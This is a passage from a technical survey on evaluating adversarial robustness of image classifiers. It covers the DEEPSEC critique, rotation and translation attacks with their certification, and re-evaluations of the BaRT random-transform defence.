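$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}c_{ik}\;\le\;\min_{k}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{ik}\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{ik}.$$

The left-hand term takes the most effective attack on each image and then averages over images. In the example it is 0%, the accuracy under the single most effective attack is 10%, and the mean over attacks is 60%. The left-hand term is the one to report, though it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

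This calculation tests a defence's claim only if every attack fits the defence's threat model. Suppose the designers claim robustness to bounded $\ell_\infty$ changes, attacks A and B stay within that bound, and attack C changes a few pixels by a large amount. The relevant figure is then 70%, because images 1 to 7 survive both A and B. The 0% figure applies to an attacker the designers never claimed to stop. Evaluators may include attacks from an attacker weaker than the one in the threat model, such as one with a smaller budget or less knowledge, because the stronger attacker could use them too.

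Carlini found that DEEPSEC violated the threat model of every defence that had stated one. For example, it tested Mądry and colleagues' method against $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, although they had designed it for $\ell_\infty$ changes below 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Carlini did not object to such tests as long as evaluators say they are departing from the original claim.

Some of the budgets were also too large to test anything useful. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual one. Other experiments went as high as 0.5 and 0.6. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same solid grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common categories its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. At 0.6 the attacker can set every pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6,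 and so draw a faint version of any other picture.

DEEPSEC's results also showed what Gilmer and colleagues called hardness inversion. An attacker on MNIST did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, although every image allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.

### Attacks prepared on the undefended model

DEEPSEC's scores would have been too high even with the correct summary, because no attack used the defended models to compute its changes. *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019) compares this to a new computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but the computer would be no more secure, because malware authors would only have to rewrite their programs for the new order.

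Ling and colleagues replied that their paper explicitly assumed an attacker who knew the model but was unaware of any defence, a setting they called "non-adaptive and white-box". They also argued that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove that a particular adaptive attack is the best.

Their second point is true, but it does not justify using attacks that ignore the defence, because even a weak adaptive attack gives a valid upper bound on robustness. "White-box" was also the wrong term for the setting, because the attacker knew only the undefended model. Carlini described the actual threat model as black-box, with no queries and only transfer attacks. He accepted that DEEPSEC's results could be informative about such attacks, and asked the team to state this limit in the abstract, introduction and conclusions.

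Before DEEPSEC's own conference took place, the paper's wording misled a speaker at another security conference. Carlini reported that the speaker quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences worked in the white-box setting. According to Carlini, most of the defences in the study had 0% robustness against the best attacks then known.

The same design distorted the comparison between attacks. For some attacks, DEEPSEC tested the defended model only on altered images that had already fooled the undefended one. The least-likely-class attack (LLC) takes one step towards the label that the model considers least probable, and its iterative version (ILLC) takes many smaller steps. Against its version of PGD adversarial training, DEEPSEC reported success rates of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, so the weaker attack appeared stronger. But DEEPSEC tested LLC on only 134 images, with about 52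 successes, and ILLC on 1,000 images, with 163 successes.

### The ranking of adversarial training

Carlini also objected that the platform's version of PGD adversarial training differed from the published method, which could explain why NAT performed better. In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019), he listed three differences. DEEPSEC trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, while the original method used only adversarial images. It used a much smaller network, although Mądry and colleagues had stressed that robustness needs a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. It also trained for 20 passes through the data, compared with 83 for the original MNIST model.

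Ling and colleagues admitted that they had mixed the images "carelessly" and promised a quick fix. They expected the error to do little harm, since an unaltered image also lies inside the perturbation set. Aleksander Mądry joined the discussion and disagreed, citing his group's finding that mixing makes models less robust. An unaltered image rarely has the highest loss in its perturbation set, so including it shifts part of the training towards ordinary accuracy.

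The DEEPSEC team defended the network and training time as fair because they were the same for every defence. Mądry agreed that such a comparison could be valid, but only if the evaluators adjusted the other settings to suit a small network and short training. He said nobody should draw broad conclusions from a setting that might severely weaken one of the methods. The ranking therefore applied at most to small, briefly trained networks facing transferred attacks. Carlini pointed out that NAT had been less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' method under every distortion measure in earlier tests with direct attacks.

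Several attacks were faulty too. The table gives their success rates on MNIST in DEEPSEC and in the work Carlini compared it with.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack, budget 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own implementation, on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA, which changes a few selected pixels | 76% | 95% | An established open-source library |
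| Basic iterative method, budget 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD, budget 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

Carlini checked four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. He did not examine the other defences, so he could not say whether they were correct.

### Variation between runs

DEEPSEC reported each result without error bars, so readers could not tell how much the result would change if someone repeated the experiment. Carlini ran the platform's own single-step attack 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Randomly selecting 1,000 test images would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so most of the variation must have had another cause, such as differences between trained models.

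A standard deviation of 6.8 points makes small differences between attacks meaningless. If two equally good attacks both vary this much and each runs once, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of $6.8\times\sqrt{2}\approx 9.6$ points. By the usual 5% standard, a gap would have to exceed about 19 points to be statistically significant. In DEEPSEC's results, PGD beat the basic iterative method by 6.8 points, but two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much in nearly half of such comparisons. Running each attack 16 times and comparing the averages would have lowered the threshold for significance to about 5 points.

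Carlini measured the variation of only one attack, so these calculations assume that the others behaved similarly. He concluded that many of the differences between attacks were not statistically significant. The rerun does not give an error bar for the defences' average scores, so the order of closely ranked defences is uncertain by an unknown amount. However, chance cannot explain the single-step attack's poor performance, because the 66% that Carlini reached with his own implementation is almost five standard deviations above the average of the 16 runs.

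### Corrections and continued use

The last recorded change to DEEPSEC's code was on 21 May 2019, according to the *DEEPSEC* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The team states on the code's front page that it reorganised all the code to make it easier to read and adapt. That work may have included the promised fix to adversarial training, but the team does not mention one there, and neither that page nor the project's home page contains a correction to the published results. The home page still offers "Version 0.0" for download.

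Carlini advised researchers not to use the platform until someone had confirmed that its remaining attacks and defences were correct, but some used it anyway. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack by Increasing the Network* (2022) relied on DEEPSEC to test whether larger networks are more robust, one of the points that DEEPSEC's version of PGD training had neglected.

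### Leaderboards with one threat model per table

RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues maintain, has a separate table for each dataset and threat model. For CIFAR-10, one table ranks models under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and another under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. A further table covers common corruptions such as noise and blur, which involve no attacker. In the two attack tables, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the AutoAttack suite, so the score is based on the worst attack for each image.

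Unlike DEEPSEC, the ranking uses attacks run directly on the defended models. Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks, especially for models whose robustness AutoAttack may have overestimated. The ranking was still in use in 2026, when Bunzel drew on its $\ell_\infty$ table for CIFAR-10.

Separate tables cannot show how a model would do against an attacker who may choose between the two kinds of change. Suppose a model's robust accuracy is 70% under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and 70% under the $\ell_2$ limit. Against an attacker who may use either, its robust accuracy is still 70% if the same images fail in both cases, but only 40% if no image fails in both. Measuring it requires running both kinds of attack on the same images and counting those that survive both.

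## Rotations and translations, a transformation space stated in full

A transformation space takes more to specify than a pixel budget, which is a single number. A paper has to state which transformations the attacker may use, in what order and over what ranges, and how to fill the parts of the image they leave empty. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, specified all of this for an attacker who may only rotate and translate an image slightly. They chose these changes partly because they happen by accident, since real objects are often tilted or off centre. The usual pixel budgets exclude most such changes.

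### Three parameters and three attacks

The attacker chooses an angle $\theta$, a horizontal shift $\delta u$ and a vertical shift $\delta v$. A pixel at position $(u,v)$, measured from the centre of the image, moves to $(u',v')$, where

$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v.$$

For example, with an angle of 30° and a horizontal shift of 3 pixels, a pixel ten places to the right of the centre moves to about (11.7, 5). Since that point falls between pixels, the software uses bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixel values.

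The rotation angle can be anything from −30° to 30°. Shifts can reach 3 pixels in each direction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are 28 and 32 pixels wide. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that the researchers used at a width of 299 pixels, shifts can reach 24 pixels. These shift limits are roughly 10% of the image size. Black pixels fill any space left empty.

Engstrom and colleagues searched this space in three ways. The gradient attack applies PGD to the three parameters instead of the pixels. It starts at a random setting, takes 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter range, and needs the model's weights. The "worst-of-k" attack draws $k$ random settings (ten in the main experiments) and keeps the one on which the model does worst. The grid attack tries five evenly spaced values for each shift and 31 for the angle (one every 2°), which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of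 every image. The worst-of-k and grid attacks need only the model's outputs.

A grid search is feasible because the attacker chooses only three numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so even an attacker limited to nudging each one up or down would have $2^{3072}$ versions to try.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained models.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
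| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The gradient attack did worse than ten random guesses on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than one.

### Why the gradient attack failed

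When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the sideways shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where a gradient gives no direction. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stays there. This had mattered little for pixel changes, because Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached much the same loss from different starting points.

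The angles that fool a model are also scattered. A classifier can misread an image at one angle, read it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misread it again. Random guessing works better here than climbing, provided enough settings fool the model. If a fifth of all settings do so for a given image, ten random draws will include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance falls below 10%, while a grid of 775 settings would contain about eight of them on average.

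If the paper had reported only the gradient attack, then the standard tool, readers would have seen a CIFAR-10 model with 63% accuracy under attack, when the true figure was at most 2.8%. Because the transformation space is fully specified, anyone who can query the model can discover the error by testing it on the 775 versions of each image. The gradient attack also failed on an ImageNet model trained on randomly rotated and shifted images. The model scored 65.96% on unaltered photographs and 66.05% under the attack, so the attack was plainly not finding the worst case.

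### The search rerun, and a finer grid

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, used the same ranges and 775-point grid on networks they had trained themselves. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations and shifts scored 58.29% on the grid, compared with 58.90% in the original paper. Their ordinarily trained network scored 9.52%, compared with 2.80% in the original. The two ordinarily trained networks both had about 92% accuracy on untransformed images, but their architectures differed.

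They confirmed that the gradient attack was weak. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.87% accuracy under it but only 69.74% on the grid. The attack was still useful for training, and one of their most robust CIFAR-10 models, with 78.93% accuracy on the grid, was trained against it.

A shared grid also makes defences easier to compare. Engstrom and colleagues had trained a model on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and reached 69.17% accuracy on the grid for CIFAR-10, about ten points better than training on random rotations and shifts alone. On ImageNet, the same change raised accuracy from 32.90% to 52.76%. Readers can compare Yang and colleagues' 78.93% with the CIFAR-10 figure because both papers tested the same transformations, although differences in architecture may account for part of the gain.

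The 775-point grid still leaves gaps of 2° and, on CIFAR-10, 1.5 pixels. Yang and colleagues also tested some models on a finer grid of 10 × 10 × 75 = 7,500 points. Accuracy fell in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The largest drop was from 68.14% to 65.69%, on CIFAR-10. They judged the difference small and kept the coarser grid to save computing time.

That check covers only models trained to resist rotations and shifts. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models already have too little accuracy to lose much more, but the accuracy of the undefended MNIST and ImageNet models might have fallen further. The finer grid may also have missed some failures that the coarser one catches. If its values are evenly spaced, the ten shifts between −3 and 3 pixels do not include zero, so it never tests a pure rotation. Counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly at every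 point on both grids could have lowered the measured accuracy further.

### Borders, combinations and other transformations

Engstrom and colleagues checked whether the models were failing only because corners of the picture had disappeared. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view, and ordinary models still scored only 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet under the grid attack, so cropping was not the cause. They also tried filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge instead of black. Models trained with one fill and tested with the other lost a significant amount of accuracy, so a paper that said only "rotations up to 30°" would leave out something that changes the result.

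Whether the attacker may combine transformations matters just as much. On MNIST, 89.80% of images survived every shift on the grid and 70.98% survived every rotation. At most 39.22% failed either test, so at least 60.78% survived both. Only 26.02% survived the combined search. For at least 34.76% of the images, then, the attacker had to rotate and shift the image at the same time.

Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, trace one cause of such interactions to interpolation. The slope of a bilinearly interpolated image changes abruptly at each pixel centre, which adds absolute-value terms to the model's response. Suppose one of these terms is $|a+b|$, where $a=1$ comes from the rotation and $b=-1$ from the shift. The real effect is zero, but adding the two separate effects gives 2. In a CIFAR-10 search, transformations chosen with the combined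 formula changed the model's label 51 times, and those chosen by adding separate effects changed it 41 times. Bounja and Sakat state that their method does not certify a network.

The grid results do not apply to zooming, shearing or a rotation of 40°. Robustness to one kind of change often does not carry over to another. An MNIST model trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 1.20% on the rotation and shift grid, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary model. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) similarly reports that adding global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image, made networks much more robust to shifts but gave no significant benefit against rotation or scaling.

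### From a grid to a proof

An attacker can choose a setting between the points of any grid, however fine. Proving robustness over a continuous range requires some limit on what can happen between those points, and researchers have found two main ways to supply one.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, used randomised smoothing, in which the model classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label leads by enough, it provably stays the same for every image within some distance $R$. They applied this test at many angles across the range and calculated how far any image in between could be from its nearest tested neighbour. If that distance is always below $R$, the proof covers every angle in the range. The lead is estimated from random samples, so each certificate could be wrong, with a probability they set at 0.1%.

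In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, a system whose guarantees do not depend on chance. For each pixel, DeepG samples a few angles, draws a straight line just below the sampled brightness values, and then lowers the line until it lies below the true curve at every angle. To find out how far to lower it, the system uses a limit $L$ on how fast the gap between curve and line can change. If the gap is $r$ at the midpoint of an interval of width $w$, it cannot be smaller than

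$$r-\frac{Lw}{2}$$

anywhere in the interval. Narrower intervals make this bound tighter.

In their worked example, one pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops from 0.98 to 0.44 as the angle $\varphi$ goes from 0.1 to 0.7 radians. The line $1.07-0.90\varphi$ lies on or below all five samples. But at an angle of zero it gives 1.07, brighter than any pixel can be, so it is not a valid lower bound. The system finds a maximum error of about 0.08, adds a tolerance of 0.02 and lowers the line to $0.97-0.90\varphi$. It draws an upper line in the same way. A separate program, the verifier, then tries to prove that the network gives the right label to every image whose pixels all lie between their lines.

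Some of the images the verifier checks are not rotations of the original, so it can fail even when the network is robust. The share of original images it certifies is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Certified ranges in 2026

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) rewrote DeepG's calculations for graphics processors. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of proof to camera movements, provided the scene is mostly flat, like a road sign or a runway. The table lists some of their results alongside earlier ones from smoothing. It does not rank the methods, because the networks differ.

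| Source | Images | Range | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±30° | 63.6% |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | MNIST | Rotation, ±30° | 98% |
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±10° | 65% |
| Cohen and colleagues | TinyImageNet | Rotation, ±5° | 18% |
| Durand and colleagues | MNIST | Camera turning sideways, 0–5° | 25% |
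| Durand and colleagues | Runway photographs | Camera rotation, 1° | 1% |

Li and colleagues also attacked their smoothed models. On CIFAR-10 the strongest attack left 69.2% accuracy, so robust accuracy on their 500 test images was between 63.6% and 69.2%, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate. On ImageNet their attacks left 37.8% accuracy for the certified model and 37.0% for an ordinary one, so the certificate provided a guarantee but little visible gain in robustness. The certificate also covers a slightly different space from Engstrom and colleagues', because Li and colleagues black out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the image.

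Most of the recent progress is in speed. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, DeepG took about 2,390 seconds per image, and Cohen and colleagues certified the same 65% in 1.9 seconds per image. Speed also improves the certificates, because it lets the verifier divide the range into smaller pieces. On one MNIST network, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of images with pieces 6° wide and 98% with pieces 1° wide. The network was the same, so the 12-point difference came from loose bounds on the wider pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) had tightened the bounds by using several line segments for each pixel. That method certified 91% with 6° pieces but took 28.3 seconds per image, while Cohen and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds per image for their 98%.

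An uncertified image is not necessarily misclassified, so the low figures for camera movement do not demonstrate the vulnerabilities that Durand and colleagues say they reveal. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for sideways turns of up to 1° to zero at 10°, but part of that drop could come from the certification method, since they note that large movements make the pixel curves harder to enclose tightly. The runway classifier had no robustness training and may well be fragile, and a search that found views it misclassifies would show how fragile it is.

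None of the results in the table covers rotations and shifts together. Cohen and colleagues say their mathematics extends to combinations, but they tested one kind of transformation at a time. They divided rotations of ±30° into 60 pieces, and shifts of up to one pixel each way into 100. The computation required rises steeply with each added parameter. At the same fineness, the full space that Engstrom and colleagues defined for MNIST would need 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 pieces for every image.

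## The Barrage of Random Transforms defence

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) set out to build one strong defence from many individually weak ones. In the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), the defender randomly transforms the image. A grid search can cover small rotations and shifts fairly well, but BaRT has far too many possible results to list.

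BaRT has 25 image transformations in ten groups: colour precision, JPEG compression, swirling, noise, changes to the image's frequencies, zooming, colour space, contrast, greyscale and denoising. For each image, the defence picks some of the groups at random, takes one transformation from each, sets the strength of each transformation at random and applies them in random order. A classifier trained on images transformed in the same way then labels the result.

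The abstract claims "up to a 24x improvement in accuracy" over earlier work. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team's own account, gives the numbers behind the claim. Under attack, an adversarially trained ImageNet model labelled 1.5% of images correctly, while BaRT labelled 36% correctly with ten transformations and 16% with five. On unaltered images, BaRT scored 65%, compared with 76% for the same type of network without the defence.

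The ratio is so large partly because 1.5% is so small. If an image counts as correct when the right label is among the model's top five guesses, the figures become 57% and 5.5%, a ratio of about ten. The comparison model was also weak, since it had been trained only against single-step attacks and the test used PGD, a multi-step attack.

The BaRT team tried to attack their defence properly. They confirmed that they could defeat each transformation on its own every time. They attacked the combination with EOT, averaging each gradient over as many as 40 random draws, and BPDA, training a small network to imitate each transformation. The attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines, and the team invited others to find better ones.

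### Why a large random space need not protect

BaRT can choose and order five of its ten groups in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways, before it randomly sets the strength of each transform. With all ten groups there are 3,628,800 orders, or about 2.4 billion sequences once the choice of transform within each group is included.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) attributes BaRT's success to the size of this space. NVIDIA likewise hoped to make an attack so demanding that nobody would try it. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues) calls it a common belief that randomness makes adversarial inputs harder to find.

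But an attacker who uses EOT does not have to try every sequence, only to estimate an average. Let $g$ be the true average gradient over the defence's distribution $T$, and let $\hat g_n$ be the attacker's estimate from $n$ independent draws. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_n-g\|^2=\frac{V}{n},\qquad V=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)-g\big\|^2 .$$

$V$ is the variance, which measures how much the gradient changes from one draw to the next. The number of possible transformations does not appear in the formula. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

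Suppose two defences each have 30,240 sequences. In the first, the gradient at some pixel is always between 0.9 and 1.1, so the attacker needs only one draw to know which way to change the pixel. In the second, the gradient is 11 for half the sequences and −9 for the other half. The average is again 1, but the typical error after ten draws is $10/\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$, so the attacker will often move the pixel the wrong way. Reducing the typical error to 0.5 takes 400 draws. These figures would be the same if either defence had a billion more sequences of the same kind.

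A bigger pool can still make an attack harder if its transformations produce gradients in more varied directions, and BaRT's did. The average absolute cosine similarity between successive PGD steps, where 1 means the same or opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones, fell from 0.374 with one transformation to 0.016 with ten. BaRT's developers concluded that no single alteration could fool most of the combinations. Noise in the gradient estimates would produce the same pattern, because two poor estimates of the same gradient also point in unrelated directions. Telling the two explanations apart required attacking such a defence with less noisy gradients.

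### Rebuilding BaRT without its code

BaRT's developers published a code fragment for each transformation, with the range of its strengths. JPEG quality, for instance, ran from 55 to 95. They set these ranges by eye, using ten training images, so that they could still recognise the transformed images. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, point out that the original paper did not justify its choice of transformations or their settings. The developers helped them with details but could not release the official code or the trained weights, so Sitawarin and colleagues had to rebuild the defence.

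The rebuilt version was close to the original but left out seam carving, which removes the least noticeable lines of pixels, because the algorithm was patented and no longer available as open-source code. It also left out one denoising method whose published code was incomplete and another that ran too slowly. That left 26 transformations, counting each kind of noise separately, and the defence applied ten of them to each image.

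Sitawarin and colleagues tested the rebuilt defence on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Every attack used PGD with EOT and 40 steps, and the attacks differed only in how they computed gradients through the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested a version of the defence that used only transformations with usable gradients of their own.

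| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy, full rebuild | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained imitation networks, as in the original evaluation | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity (pretend the transformation did nothing) | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradient where one exists, imitation network elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Using the trained networks gave the weakest attack, weaker even than ignoring the transformations on the backward pass. Most of BaRT's transformations did not need an approximation, and using their exact gradients cut the accuracy of the full rebuild by more than half.

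The crop transformation shows how an imitation network can fail. In the original defence, it cut 10 to 50 pixels from each edge and enlarged the rest to full size, so a corner pixel in the result came from up to 50 pixels further in. The imitation network had five layers with 5 × 5 filters, which reach two pixels in any direction, and one layer with 3 × 3 filters, which reach one. An output pixel could therefore depend only on input pixels at most 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 pixels away, so no amount of training could have taught the network to crop an image 224 pixels wide.

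The problem did not show in the networks' training scores. All had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, and the attacker's perturbation budget was only about 0.06. A close match in output also does not guarantee a close match in gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest two further causes. The networks were trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. The attack also multiplies the gradients of ten transformations, so one bad gradient can ruin the result.

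They recommended that later defences of this kind use only differentiable transformations. The aim is to make these defences easier to attack, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is poor.

### A tuned defence and a less noisy attack

BaRT might have done badly only because its settings were poor. To rule this out, Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defence of this type they could. They started from 33 transformation types and set their strengths and probabilities with Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that trained and attacked one version after another. The final Imagenette defence drew 14 of 18 types for each copy of an image and averaged the classifier's predictions over 20 copies. This defence can choose and order the 14 types in about 267 trillion ways, more than 70 million times as many as BaRT's ten groups allow.

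They also improved the attack, mainly by reducing the noise in its gradients. The usual EOT attack computes the loss separately for each transformed copy and then averages. Theirs first averaged the classifier's raw scores over the copies,

$$F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i(x)),\qquad L=\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)-F_y(x),$$

and then raised $L$, the lead of the best wrong label $j$ over the correct label $y$. They also gave more weight to gradients that travel through the network's shortcut connections, and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so that random errors tend to cancel.

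At each step, the attack also used the same order of transformations for all its copies and varied only each transformation's strength and whether it was applied. This made the gradient slightly wrong on average but less noisy. This change alone cut accuracy under the usual EOT attack from 70.79% to 51.44%. Because the attack sampled only one order per step, even thousands of steps would cover a negligible share of the 267 trillion.

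| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255) | Imagenette (budget 16/255) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| Usual EOT attack | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

So nearly every Imagenette image had a single alteration that fools most of the combinations, but the usual attack had not found it. Both the new loss and the momentum mattered. With momentum but not the new loss, the attack left 23% accuracy. With the new loss and shortcut weighting but not momentum, it left 51%.

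The usual attack overestimated robustness by only four points on CIFAR-10, so its error on one dataset can't be used to correct results on another. The tuned defence also kept some real robustness on CIFAR-10, where an undefended network scored 0%. But the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.30% in the same comparison, and 37.10% on Imagenette. Training the random defence on adversarial examples raised its score to 41.30% on CIFAR-10 but only 8.68% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 attack steps per training example on Imagenette, and their attack needs more than a thousand before its effect levels off.

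### Why the usual checks missed the weakness

A common way to check an attack is to run it longer or with more samples and see whether accuracy keeps falling. The BaRT paper did this with five transformations, and increasing PGD from 40 to 520 steps lowered accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. The paper took this as further evidence that an attacker could make no more progress.

The tuned Imagenette defence shows why that inference is unsafe. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran the usual EOT attack for 200 steps with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step, accuracy stayed between 74% and 76%. Increasing the steps from 200 to 800 lowered it by less than two percentage points. An evaluator would have concluded that the attack had converged and that robust accuracy was about 70%, but a different attack reduced it to 6.34%. With the new loss, quadrupling the samples did lower accuracy, from 70.67% to 62.48%.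 A plateau may therefore come from the attack's design, and running the same attack with more computing power will not reveal this.

AutoAttack did even worse than the usual EOT attack. Its attacks are built for speed and generally stop as soon as the model misclassifies the image. This makes sense against an ordinary network, which always gives the same image the same label. A random defence may misclassify an image once by chance and label it correctly on the next draw, so the attack can stop too early, at an alteration that works only some of the time.

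Sitawarin and colleagues also scored AutoAttack more generously, counting the attack on an image as successful if the model misclassified it at least once during the attack. Accuracy was still 77.34%. Under the usual scoring, AutoAttack's mode for random defences left accuracy at 88.62%, almost the same as with no attack.

### The limits of judging a rebuilt defence

The 6.34% accuracy is for a defence that Sitawarin and colleagues designed themselves, not for BaRT. Their rebuild of BaRT scored 25.24% on Imagenette. This is not comparable with the 36% in the original work, which was measured on ImageNet's thousand categories, because random guessing would score 10% on Imagenette but 0.1% on ImageNet.

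The experiment is much stronger as a test of the original evaluation method. The rebuilt defence, the images and the budget stayed the same while the gradient changed, and accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. The original evaluation used the same kind of imitation network, which could not have reproduced a large crop either. Its accuracy figures are therefore very probably too high, but nobody can say by how much without the original weights. The transformations missing from the rebuilt defence might have made the original somewhat harder to attack. So might its selection method, which took one transformation from each chosen group instead of drawing from a single pool.

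Other groups rebuilt BaRT for CIFAR-10 and got very different defences. In *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020), ten transformations cut accuracy on unaltered images to about 48%. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022), a version with ten transformations kept 92.5% accuracy on unaltered images. Because the two versions differ by more than 44 points before any attack, "BaRT on CIFAR-10" does not identify one particular defence, even though Kaleel Mahmood worked on both papers.

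Both papers contain some evidence in BaRT's favour. Mahmood and colleagues studied an attacker who cannot see the weights but can query the defence and train an imitation of it. The better versions of BaRT raised accuracy under this attack by more than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, BaRT raised accuracy by at least 12 points against an attacker with all the training data, but mostly did no better than an undefended network against attackers with less. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that designers would have to choose the transformations separately for each dataset.

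Rathbun and colleagues objected that the new attack by Sitawarin and colleagues requires differentiable transformations, which the original BaRT did not guarantee. This is true of that attack, but the test that left 25% accuracy did include non-differentiable transformations. Rathbun and colleagues tested their version of BaRT against their own attack, which combined EOT with momentum. Accuracy was 3.4% with one transformation, 15% with five and 43.5% with ten.

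That rise is consistent with a longer barrage protecting better, but also with a noisier gradient, because the attack took only ten steps with ten samples each. Rathbun and colleagues attributed this limit to the amount of computation the attack needs. Another run in the same comparison left 23.2% accuracy with ten transformations, so 43.5% was not close to the worst case. Rathbun and colleagues had chosen BaRT partly because it reportedly kept 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a customised attack, but that figure came from the tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues, which used different transformations and settings.

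### Randomised defences in 2025 and 2026

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* still listed BaRT among the best defences of 2023, a year after the re-evaluation, and new papers still treat randomness as protection. *MOAT* (2026) defends vision transformers, a type of image model, against inputs designed to make them run slowly. It resizes each image by a random factor and rounds values, and the paper argues that an attacker would need EOT, "significantly increasing attack cost". With ten samples per step, the attack takes about ten times as much computation, which a determined attacker can usually manage. BPDA was designed to handle steps like the rounding. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), on a defence that runs a graphics processor at reduced voltage, is more cautious and acknowledges that EOT can recover usable gradients from random defences.

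Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, blame the failure of earlier random defences on gradients that agree too much, and not on too little randomness. This matches the variance formula. Their own defence, DRIFT, places several small trained filters in front of a classifier and trains them so that their gradients point in different directions while their predictions stay the same. For two filters with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, training reduces the squared cosine similarity

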